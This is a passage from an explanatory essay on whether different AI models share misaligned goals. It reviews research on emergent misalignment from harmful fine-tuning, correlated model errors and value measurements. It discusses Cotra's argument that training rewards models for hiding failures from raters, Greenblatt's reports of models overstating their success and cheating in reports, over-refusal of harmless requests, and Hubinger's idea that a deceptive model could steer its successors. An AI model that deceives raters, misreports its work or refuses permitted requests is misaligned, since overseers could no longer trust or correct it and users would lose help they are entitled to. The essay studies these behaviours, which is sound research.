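Three harmful fine-tunes of this model, on medical, financial and sports advice, also changed its activations in nearly the same direction. Their similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights of a matching kind. Nadaf then tested whether the persona subspace caused the misalignment:

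| Change to the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona direction added to the original model, without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% |

These results are strong evidence that the fine-tuning drew on something the base model already had. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful lesson, so Nadaf can't tell whether the removal blocked misalignment in particular or the ability to play a bad character at all. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the model may have other ways to produce harmful answers.

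### Shared attention heads

Similar activations could still come from different parts of a network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tune into the base model and measured how far this moved the activations toward that fine-tune's misalignment direction.

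Of the 368 heads ranked this way, three were among the top five in all three fine-tunes. Three random lists of five would share even one head only about once in 1,100 tries. That comparison makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because some heads may have a large influence whatever the model is trained on.

Haseeb and Tahir also replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with the base model's outputs, which reduced misalignment much more than replacing random heads in the same layers:

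| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three common heads were also partly interchangeable. When the researchers moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tune to another, the transplants restored on average 59 to 119 percent of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. The replacement and transplant tests used only nine questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The misalignment that remained after replacement must come from other parts of the network.

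### Medical advice and insecure code

These three sets of fine-tunes were all trained on harmful advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tunes trained on a wider range of data and found much less agreement between them. One dataset taught the model unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets as code without changing the content, so that medical advice, for example, became the output of a short program.

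| Base model | Fine-tunes compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

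Bad medical advice thus had more in common with odd musical tastes than with the same medical advice in the form of code.

Li and colleagues also removed misalignment directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28 percent. A developer who found a misalignment direction in one fine-tune and removed it from another could therefore make the second model worse. The comparison has no random direction as a control, so some of the increase may come from the disturbance that removing any direction would cause to the model's activations.

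### What could reconcile the results

The format of the training data explains much of the disagreement. Soligo and colleagues, Nadaf, and Haseeb and Tahir found high similarity between models fine-tuned to answer requests for advice. Li and colleagues also found high similarity between advice models, and found low similarity only when they compared advice or conversation with code. Nadaf's persona subspaces did include code, but Nadaf derived them from the original model as it processed descriptions of a speaker, not from a model fine-tuned to write insecure code.

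A simple calculation shows how format could have this effect. Suppose a misalignment direction is the sum of three perpendicular vectors, for harmful intent, format and subject, with squared lengths of 1, 6 and 2. Two advice fine-tunes on different subjects share intent and format, so their cosine similarity is (1 + 6)/9, or about 0.78. An advice fine-tune and a code fine-tune share only intent, so their similarity is 1/9, or about 0.11. Two models can therefore share a small harmful component even when their similarity is low, and a high similarity may come mostly from format. This could explain why the code model's direction did not help correct the medical model, but not why removing it made that model worse.

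Separate evidence suggests that fine-tuning on insecure code and on harmful advice changes the model in partly the same way. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned fine-tune they examined, including the one trained on insecure code. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tunes.

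The fine-tunes still behaved differently. Those trained on code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. The insecure-code model had the most unusual mix of active features. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because they generated its training data differently.

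Format also affects when a model misbehaves. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4o trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even the version trained on 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when the models' instructions resembled the coding examples, misalignment rose with the share of insecure code in training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly finds that misalignment spreads easily between subjects but much less between tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject tends to tutor badly in others, but is less likely to misbehave when asked to do something else.

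Li and colleagues offer a more general account. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, harmful fine-tunes tended to give more harmful answers to test questions that were closer to their training data, as measured in the base model's activations before fine-tuning. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. When they instead told the original models to act evil, distance had no consistent effect. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not simply a switch to an evil persona. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that a model's activations before fine-tuning can be used to predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterward.

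The two accounts are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens a bad character mainly in situations that resemble the training examples. Models fine-tuned on harmful advice would then look alike partly because their training examples are similar, and partly because most of the test questions are requests for advice or opinions.

Some fine-tunes of one model go wrong in unrelated ways. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on answers that were appropriate in their own setting, such as advice to preserve research data. The models then wrongly recommended keeping or sharing app users' private data. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4 percent to between 12 and 31 percent, while most other kinds of misalignment hardly changed. Two similar training sets, on gender and physical safety, also caused mostly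 narrow problems, and the misalignment directions for the three sets were nearly perpendicular. Nothing in the training examples suggested a malicious speaker, so there may have been no common character for the fine-tunes to strengthen.

### A checkpoint as a common ancestor

Nadaf points out that Soligo and colleagues' fine-tunes use independent data but share a base model. The same is true of Nadaf's own three fine-tunes and of Haseeb and Tahir's. Haseeb and Tahir also froze the original weights and trained only a small addition to them, so each of their fine-tunes still contains the whole base model. They could therefore look for the same head in all three. The parts of networks trained from different starting weights would not naturally match in this way.

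Every fine-tune inherits the base model's weights, much as every person inherits the same basic brain design. Training on different kinds of harmful data may bring out the same character because each copy starts with that character.

Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria provide a closer parallel. All twelve lost the ability to grow on ribose, but they descended from a common ancestor, so their shared loss doesn't show that bacteria in general tend to lose the ability. Similarly, agreement among fine-tunes of one checkpoint, however many there are, can't show that models without a common origin would converge.

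Whether other developers' models have a similar bad character depends partly on where it came from. Nadaf used a checkpoint that had already been trained as an assistant, so the persona subspace could have come from pretraining or from later training. If it came from pretraining, other developers' models may well have something similar, because they are trained on much of the same text.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated features linked to misalignment. They found many stories about villains, manipulation and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but models fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material gave misaligned answers up to about 10 percent of the time. The search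 shows what text activates the features, but not that such text created them. The researchers also used an open collection of web pages because the developers had not published their training data.

### Tests across base models

Vetter and colleagues also studied four models from three families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Fine-tuning on harmful advice about medicine, law and security made all four misaligned, at rates of 17 to 35 percent. In every model, it strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and weakened features related to refusal and empathy. But the feature that most effectively caused misalignment differed between models. In Gemma 3 it represented a harmful assistant with no restrictions, and in Qwen2.5 a Machiavellian strategist. The models could therefore take on similar kinds of bad character, though not necessarily the same one.

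Emergent misalignment can occur in models that don't share a pretrained checkpoint. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on four models with different pretraining data, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after each of three harmful fine-tunes.

However, the size of the effect varies widely between base models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower for alignment than versions trained on secure code. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the gaps were only 0.1 and 0.4 points, small enough to be due to chance.

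Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison, fine-tuning eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets. They measured changes in eight behaviors, including deception, flattery and discrimination, as a share of the room each behavior had to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and 80 percent afterward, the change is the increase divided by the largest possible increase, or 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The average change over all behaviors and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Qwen3.8-27B may have barely changed because the fine-tuning method leaves much of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral-3-14B also became less capable, so some of its errors may reflect lost ability.

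Deception rose in every model, though by only 0.005 in Qwen3.8-27B, and it was the behavior that changed most in nine of the 13 datasets. This suggests that different base models share this tendency. But models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so some of these differences may come from the random seed.

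*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) is the most direct test of whether different base models share a misalignment direction. Syed trained small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code. Activations in different models have different meanings and often different lengths, so Syed fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and used it to transfer the misalignment direction.

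Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the unwanted behavior by 21 to 51 responses out of 115. Subtracting random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models. Directions translated from another model reduced the behavior in six of 12 pairings, by 13 to 46 responses. But random or perpendicular directions worked about as well in those tests, so these reductions are not evidence that the models share a direction.

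Syed's result doesn't rule out a shared direction either, because a linear map may fail to translate a direction that two models do share. The experiment also measured misalignment by counting references to code or insecure programming in answers to questions unrelated to code. Inserting code into a recipe is odd, but it doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned a harmful goal. A better test would train separately pretrained models on the same harmful advice and compare their directions for harmful answers, with random directions as a control.

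## Models from different developers

Researchers who compared harmful fine-tunes across base models trained every model on the same harmful data. Commercial developers independently choose their architectures, mixes of training text and post-training, so any wrong goal that all their models share has to come from *b*, the part of the departure common to all models.

### Turning choices into utilities

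In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for common preferences in 23 language models, 18 open and five proprietary. They used 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates Earth. The researchers showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias toward one letter.

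They then converted the choices into utilities, which are numbers that show how strongly a model favors each outcome. Models sometimes contradict themselves, so the researchers gave each outcome *x* a range of utilities that follows a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

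where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose that lower poverty has a mean utility of 1 and the kayak a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose lower poverty 84 percent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the choices a model actually made.

Utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. A model's preferences form a cycle if, for example, it prefers a horse to a kayak, a kayak to $10, and $10 to a horse. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three options formed a cycle.

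### Similar utilities and similar faults

Each model has a list of 500 mean utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared these lists by cosine similarity, which other researchers used to compare misalignment directions. The lists were more alike among models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes this, since models that learn to describe the world from the same text may also learn to evaluate it in the same way. They did not vary the data, so their comparison can't test this explanation. The comparison may also include many related models, since 14 of the 33 models in the paper's appendix are versions of Qwen and nine are versions of Llama. However, the researchers report the same trend across model families.

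A high similarity between utilities does not show that two models have the same faults. Consider three outcomes and two imaginary models:

| | Poverty falls | You receive a kayak | Asteroid strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended utilities | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Model A | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Model A's departure | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Model B's departure | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The two models' utilities have a cosine similarity of 0.87, mostly because both assign negative utility to asteroid strikes. But their departures from the intended utilities have a similarity of −1, because one model's utility for kayaks is too low and the other's is too high. To measure shared misalignment, researchers would have to subtract the intended utilities first, but no developer has published a full list of them.

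Some of the paper's other results come closer to showing a shared fault. On 150 proposals for US policy, most models had very similar, left-leaning preferences. A developer who wanted a politically neutral model would consider this an error that competitors' models also make. The researchers also calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Presumably nobody at OpenAI intended that, but a result for one model doesn't show whether other developers' models have the same bias.

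### Whether forced choices reveal values

Critics object that anyone forced to choose between two strange options will name one, and that the answer may have little to do with how they would act. One defense is that arbitrary answers would not fit a single scale so well. Critics reply that a model could be consistent only within this narrow format.

The multiple-choice format can mislead because a model with no clear preference may favor one letter. In such cases, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and the utilities they estimated fitted the choices much better once they averaged over both orders. They also found that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages or placed them after long passages of computer code.

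In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences affect behavior. They first repeated the measurement on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of new choices on average. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations as entries in a competition. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other AI models judged pairs of entries without seeing what had been promised.

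| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising the model its favorite outcomes made no reliable difference, although the same judges easily detected the effect of asking for more effort. The utilities therefore don't work as incentives the way a prize might for a person.

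This weakens the case for treating them as goals but does not settle it. Developers train models to do good work for every user, so a model's preferences may show more clearly in its decisions than in its effort. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Models also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful (last row of the table), so some values do affect their work.

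### Newer models

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (2026) applies a similar method to six newer models from five developers, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models choose between pairs of people, companies or countries, for example by saying which they trust more. Parikh writes in *The One-Word Census* (2026) that the dashboard shows that models rank the world almost identically.

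In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey. They asked each model 150,000 questions and converted both groups' answers into scores on ten values, such as power, tradition and concern for others' welfare. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range, and most were further from the nearest country's average than any two countries were from each other. Large proprietary models clustered more tightly than small open ones.

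The researchers also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the population of any country. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people. The models' shared shift away from human averages is better evidence of a large *b*. But developers train assistants to sound open-minded and considerate, so they may have intended part of this shift.

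*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities? (2026)*, by contrast, found no sign that leading models share one set of priorities. It inferred the priorities of models and of physicians from clinical decisions, then measured how much the members of each group differed, on a scale where identical priorities score zero. The models averaged 0.100 and the physicians 0.114. The uncertainty in each figure is larger than the gap between them, but this doesn't establish that the two groups are equally varied.

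### When any answer is correct

When training doesn't distinguish between goals, as in CoinRun, models are likely to share a wrong goal only if they resolve the ambiguity in the same way. Parikh measured something similar with 96 harmless questions. He asked 105 models from more than 20 developers for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, a tool or a flower, and each model answered most of the questions eight times. Hundreds of trees would have been correct, but "oak" made up 95 percent of the answers. The models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

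People also favor certain answers, but less strongly. In the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data, the most common answer made up 69 percent of models' responses and 36 percent of people's first responses. Only 31 percent of people named the oak first. The human data came from American students around 2004, so a broader group would probably have varied more.

Word frequency alone does not explain the models' favorite answers. Of the answers that models gave in each category, the favorite was also the most common word in text in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more common in text than "carrot", yet only four of 828 answers named it as a vegetable.

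Parikh traced the agreement through training, using open models whose developers had released a checkpoint from each stage. Before any post-training, the base models already ranked the other models' favorite answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. The largest shift toward the common answers came during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In one model with 32 billion weights, the share of answers that matched the common favorite rose from 23 to 54 percent at this stage, partly because the model was learning to answer questions at all.

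"Serendipity" was different because the base version of that model never chose it in 199 tries, while the fine-tuned version chose it 14 percent of the time. Different developers' models can therefore acquire the same arbitrary habit after pretraining, perhaps because their fine-tuning examples are similar or because some were trained on the outputs of other developers' models. Although a favorite word is not a goal, the census shows that models with different designs can make the same arbitrary choice even when nobody has rewarded it.

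### Stress-testing the rules

Models agree much less when they have to give up one good thing for another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, studied such conflicts to find gaps in model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and used three AI models to turn the pairs into requests that pit one value against the other. In one example, a user wants a short paragraph, with no caveats, telling the company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its costs. To make the requests harder, the researchers added versions in which the user plainly favors one side. They ended up with more than 410,000 requests.

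Twelve models answered them: five versions of Claude, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favors it, and then scored every answer. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each of the two values and took the larger one as the measure of disagreement:

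*D* = max( SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2 )

This *D* is unrelated to the *D* that stands for differences between developers. The researchers counted disagreement as high when it reached 1.5. If six models score 5 and six score 1, the standard deviation is 2, which counts as high. If 11 models score 3 and one scores 6, it is only about 0.8. One unusual model can push the figure past 1.5 only if it scores at or near the opposite end of the scale from the others. If 11 models score 0 and one scores 6, for example, the standard deviation is about 1.7.

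In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The researchers then identified the values that each model expressed more than the others did:

| Value | Pattern in high-disagreement requests |
|---|---|
| Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity | Strongest in Claude models |
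| Efficiency and use of resources | Strong in OpenAI models |
| Emotional depth and connection | Strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Business effectiveness, personal growth, social equity | Vary between models, with no clear pattern by developer |

Claude models refused problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, but usually explained why and offered an alternative. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse without explanation. All 12 models, whatever their developer, refused more often when a request could help someone groom children for abuse.

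Some models also responded differently from nearly all the rest. Grok 4 did so most often, partly because it agreed to requests that others treated as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second, partly because it refused harmless requests. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* used the same data to rank each model's values and found that Claude's and Grok's rankings were negatively correlated. The rankings predicted 88 percent of Grok 4's choices on requests left out of the calculation but only 62 percent of o4-mini's (guessing would get 50 percent), so some models may have no stable ranking to compare.

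Zhang, Sleight and colleagues acknowledge that they took the values from Claude's conversations and relied mainly on Claude models as judges, which could distort the comparison. They also tested only one model each from Google and xAI, so an apparent developer style could be a quirk of one release. *From Behavior to Mechanism (2026)* has the same limit, because it tested one leading model from each of six developers. It gave them the same prompts, with and without pressure to abandon their trained values. The models differed in how far they gave way and in what they did instead of complying.

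These results are compatible with the similar utilities that Mazeika and colleagues found. Almost any model will prefer less poverty to an asteroid strike. The stress test leaves out such easy cases and tests models on conflicts between things they generally value. Models from different developers seem to agree on what is good much more than on what to sacrifice for it, and even models from one company often disagree. The five OpenAI models alone showed high disagreement on 26,295 requests.

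OpenAI's models nevertheless shared some faults. The researchers checked the models' answers against OpenAI's published specification, with three AI models voting on each answer. All five OpenAI models failed on 1.1 percent of random requests and on 5.1 percent of the requests on which they disagreed most. They found that many of these requests exposed contradictions in the specification, such as between a rule to assume good intentions and a rule to avoid helping with harm. The models responded to the same flawed instructions in different ways, none of them acceptable.

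### The same wrong answers

Tests with a correct answer allow a more direct comparison of errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other, Helm, with 71. Each question on Helm had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Real pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average. On the larger leaderboard, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

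The researchers fitted an equation that separates the effects of a common developer and of accuracy. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies have an expected agreement of 0.602. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it rises to

0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 = 0.737

The first two additions are for each model's own accuracy, and the last is an extra effect when both models are accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 0.022. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable.

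Better models thus make fewer errors, but they share a larger proportion of the errors that remain. Some of this overlap could occur even between unrelated models. If a question's official answer is wrong, capable models will agree on the right one, and the test will record a shared mistake. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others. But one pair of models on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which is hard to explain without some undisclosed connection.

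Errors of knowledge are different from wrong goals, but they affect whether anyone finds wrong goals, because developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike* likewise reports that judges favor models similar to themselves. A developer that checks its model with a competitor's may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

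### Raters with the same weaknesses

Models with different designs could learn the same wrong goal if the people who grade them make the same mistakes. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical company that trains a powerful model on many tasks and rewards it according to human judgments. People make systematic errors in judgment, so the model will sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. A model that understands how its trainers think can learn to look safe whenever they are watching and to mislead them whenever that earns more reward.

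Cotra's story is about one company, but the incentive could be the same at others. Suppose a model has failed at part of a task. It earns 4 points if it admits the failure. If it hides the failure, it earns 7 points when the rater misses it and none when the rater catches it. If raters catch a fraction *p* of hidden failures, hiding earns 7 × (1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than 4 when *p* is below 3/7, or about 43 percent.

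| Developer | Failures caught | Average reward for hiding | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 6.3 | Hiding |
| Second | 40% | 4.2 | Hiding |
| Third | 60% | 2.8 | Admitting |

The second developer's raters are four times as vigilant as the first's, yet both companies end up training their models to hide failures. The calculation does not include architecture or pretraining data. The third developer avoids the problem, so a shared human weakness gives models the same fault only when their developers' checks are too weak to offset it.

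Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions against a takeover. She makes these assumptions to explore the risk, not to predict what will happen. Her argument also depends on the model being capable enough to notice when deception helps it, although training can reinforce a deceptive habit before the model understands why it works.

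### Seeking apparent success

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes behavior of this kind in real models. When he gave them long, difficult tasks, they often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems, or stopped early and said they had finished. They sometimes cheated without saying so clearly in their reports. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually admitted at once that they had not. He calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, because the models seem to aim to look successful, sometimes in ways that make them less likely to succeed.

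Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If graders reward a report that looks complete, training will reinforce whatever makes reports look complete. He suspects the models learned a collection of habits that scored well in training, and he doesn't think they have a coherent wrong goal or intend sabotage.

His evidence that models from all developers share this fault is limited. It comes mostly from his own use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, both of which now have successors. He expects most of what he saw to apply to other companies' models, but some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. He also uses models on tasks near the limit of their abilities, where the problem is probably worst.

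If Greenblatt is right about the cause, the type of fault should depend on the type of grader. Human graders may reward flattery, automatic tests reward any trick that passes them, and AI judges reward whatever persuades an AI. Developers who use the same types of grader should see the same types of fault, though perhaps in different proportions. AI judges could be an especially strong common influence, because different AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Parikh cites earlier research in which AI judges and reward models preferred the answers that models most often give, so these graders may also push different developers' models toward the same habits.

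### Breeders who notice faults

One reply to both Cotra and Greenblatt draws on the comparison with selective breeding. Developers can inspect a model and change how it is trained, whereas no one oversaw evolution in this way. On this view, a fault shared by every developer's models should not last long once people notice it.

Some evidence supports this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused too many harmless requests, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that later Claude models refused far fewer. Greenblatt found Opus 4.6 significantly better than Opus 4.5 at finishing its work. He gave about a 70 percent chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, for tasks of similar relative difficulty. But he thought it very likely that similar faults would persist in work that even experts struggle to check.

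So correction should leave mainly the faults that are hard to see. It is less clear that it will leave mainly faults that all developers share. Suppose that ten developers each have a 20 percent chance of noticing a certain fault. If it is specific to one developer's models, the chance that its developer notices is 20 percent. If all ten have it and they look independently, the chance that at least one notices is

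1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.89

Once that developer publishes the finding, the other nine can look for the fault too. Developers would then remove shared faults faster than faults specific to one developer, and most of the remaining faults would be of the specific kind.

The calculation changes if developers don't look for faults independently. If all ten use the same test, and it has a 20 percent chance of revealing the fault, a shared fault is no easier to find than a specific one. Shared faults could even be harder to find when one weakness both causes and conceals them. A rater who can't recognize a misleading report will reward it in training and then pass the model in a safety test. Correlated errors among AI judges make this more likely, although in the check of OpenAI's models, each pair of judges agreed on only about 70 percent of the answers.

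Correction can also hide a fault without removing it. Cotra warns that punishing a model for a failed attempt to seize control could teach it to wait for a better opportunity. Greenblatt describes a less dramatic version, in which companies keep the training methods whose models behave best in use. This favors models that exploit weaknesses in training but show no sign of it afterward. Dog breeders rarely face this problem because a dog can't work out what it is being tested for.

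The breeding comparison therefore gives good reason to expect developers to fix shared faults that they can see, but no such reason for faults that the usual graders miss. Those faults are the most likely to be both shared and lasting.

### Architecture, data and post-training

On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture raised models' agreement on wrong answers by 0.076, slightly more than the 0.066 for sharing a developer. This probably overstates the effect of design, because models with the same architecture label are often fine-tunes of one base model and so share inherited weights. Most current language models are also variants of a single design, the transformer, so comparing them reveals little about what a radically different architecture would do. Models with different architectures still agree on wrong answers much more often than chance, so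 current differences in architecture do not prevent convergence.

The evidence on pretraining data is mostly indirect. Base models already lean toward the answers that other developers' models give, as one would expect if the models learned from much of the same text. But in the comparison of jailbreaks described earlier, models with different pretraining data were almost as alike as models that differed only in their pretraining seed. Those data sets may have been too similar to show the effect of a larger difference.

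Post-training seems able to make models' answers more alike or less alike. Supervised fine-tuning moved the open models in Parikh's census toward the common answers. Yet two DeepSeek releases built on the same base model favored different answers in 40 of the 96 categories, and the later release's answers were on average about a third as typical of other models. Parikh attributes the gap to post-training, though much of it arose because the later release varied its answers more. The effect of post-training on convergence probably depends on whether developers use similar examples and reward similar things. The stress test is consistent with this, since Claude and OpenAI models follow different specifications and differ in many of the values they prioritize, but its researchers note that pretraining data could also contribute to the differences.

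These comparisons between developers don't isolate the effects of architecture, data or post-training, because companies change all three together. The most accurate models also tend to be the newest, the largest and the most heavily post-trained. An experiment with two architectures, two data mixtures and five seeds would need 20 pretraining runs, and applying two kinds of post-training to each would produce 40 models. Researchers could afford that with small models, but those may be a poor guide to larger ones, because different models' preferences and errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

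## Copies, fine-tunes and successors of one model

Many AI models are related, because developers copy a model, train it further, or use it to help build the next one. A model's weights are a file, so anyone who has the file can make an exact copy of everything the model learned. Humans can pass on only some of what they learn by teaching, and the rest is lost when they die.

Inheritance of this kind should make related models much more alike than parents and children are. But if two unrelated models start with different faults and each passes its own on faithfully, their descendants will also have different faults.

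### Hubinger's case for shared goals

In 2020 two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, debated how alike advanced AI systems would be. Hubinger expected them to be very alike, mainly because of costs. Training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has trained one can run many copies, and will adapt it to new jobs instead of training a new one. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to buy or license the model than to train a rival. A government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI may train its own, but a failed run would be so expensive that its safest plan is to imitate what has already worked. Less careful groups may eventually build an equivalent, but Hubinger expected the leading systems to be far ahead by then.

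Shah asked why misaligned models should also share the same wrong goals. Hubinger gave four reasons:

- Exact copies of a model have the same goals.
- Developers will use existing models to help build new ones, and a deceptive model could steer its successors toward its own goals.
- Fine-tuning mostly preserves the wrong goals a model already has.
- Separate training runs tend to produce the same proxies if the training process stays the same. A proxy is a goal that stands in for the intended one, such as reaching the end of the level instead of the coin.

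Another participant suggested that failures of this last kind would produce random goals. Hubinger replied that the goals might look random to humans but would vary little between runs, because inductive bias favors proxies that are simple or quick to compute. The maze agents that split between the red and green channels are a counterexample, though a very small one. If Hubinger is right, aligned and misaligned advanced models are unlikely to coexist, humans are less likely to get early warning, and it matters a great deal whether the first advanced model is aligned.

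### Shah's reply

Shah objected that systems can be similar in some ways but not others. He expected developers to use similar algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, as they already did with GPT-3, and he thought alignment depended heavily on fine-tuning. He did expect most systems to end up similarly aligned, but only because people would try to align them.

He also argued that humans are more alike than AI systems will be. Producing humans through evolution took a great deal of resources, and each new human is a slightly changed copy of earlier ones. Nobody is trying to build a rival species. Parents try to make their children behave as they do, and children grow up in broadly similar surroundings. By contrast, GPT-3 learned from ordinary text, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from entirely different data. Yet humans still deceive one another and fail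 to cooperate, so similarity alone would not make AI systems act together.

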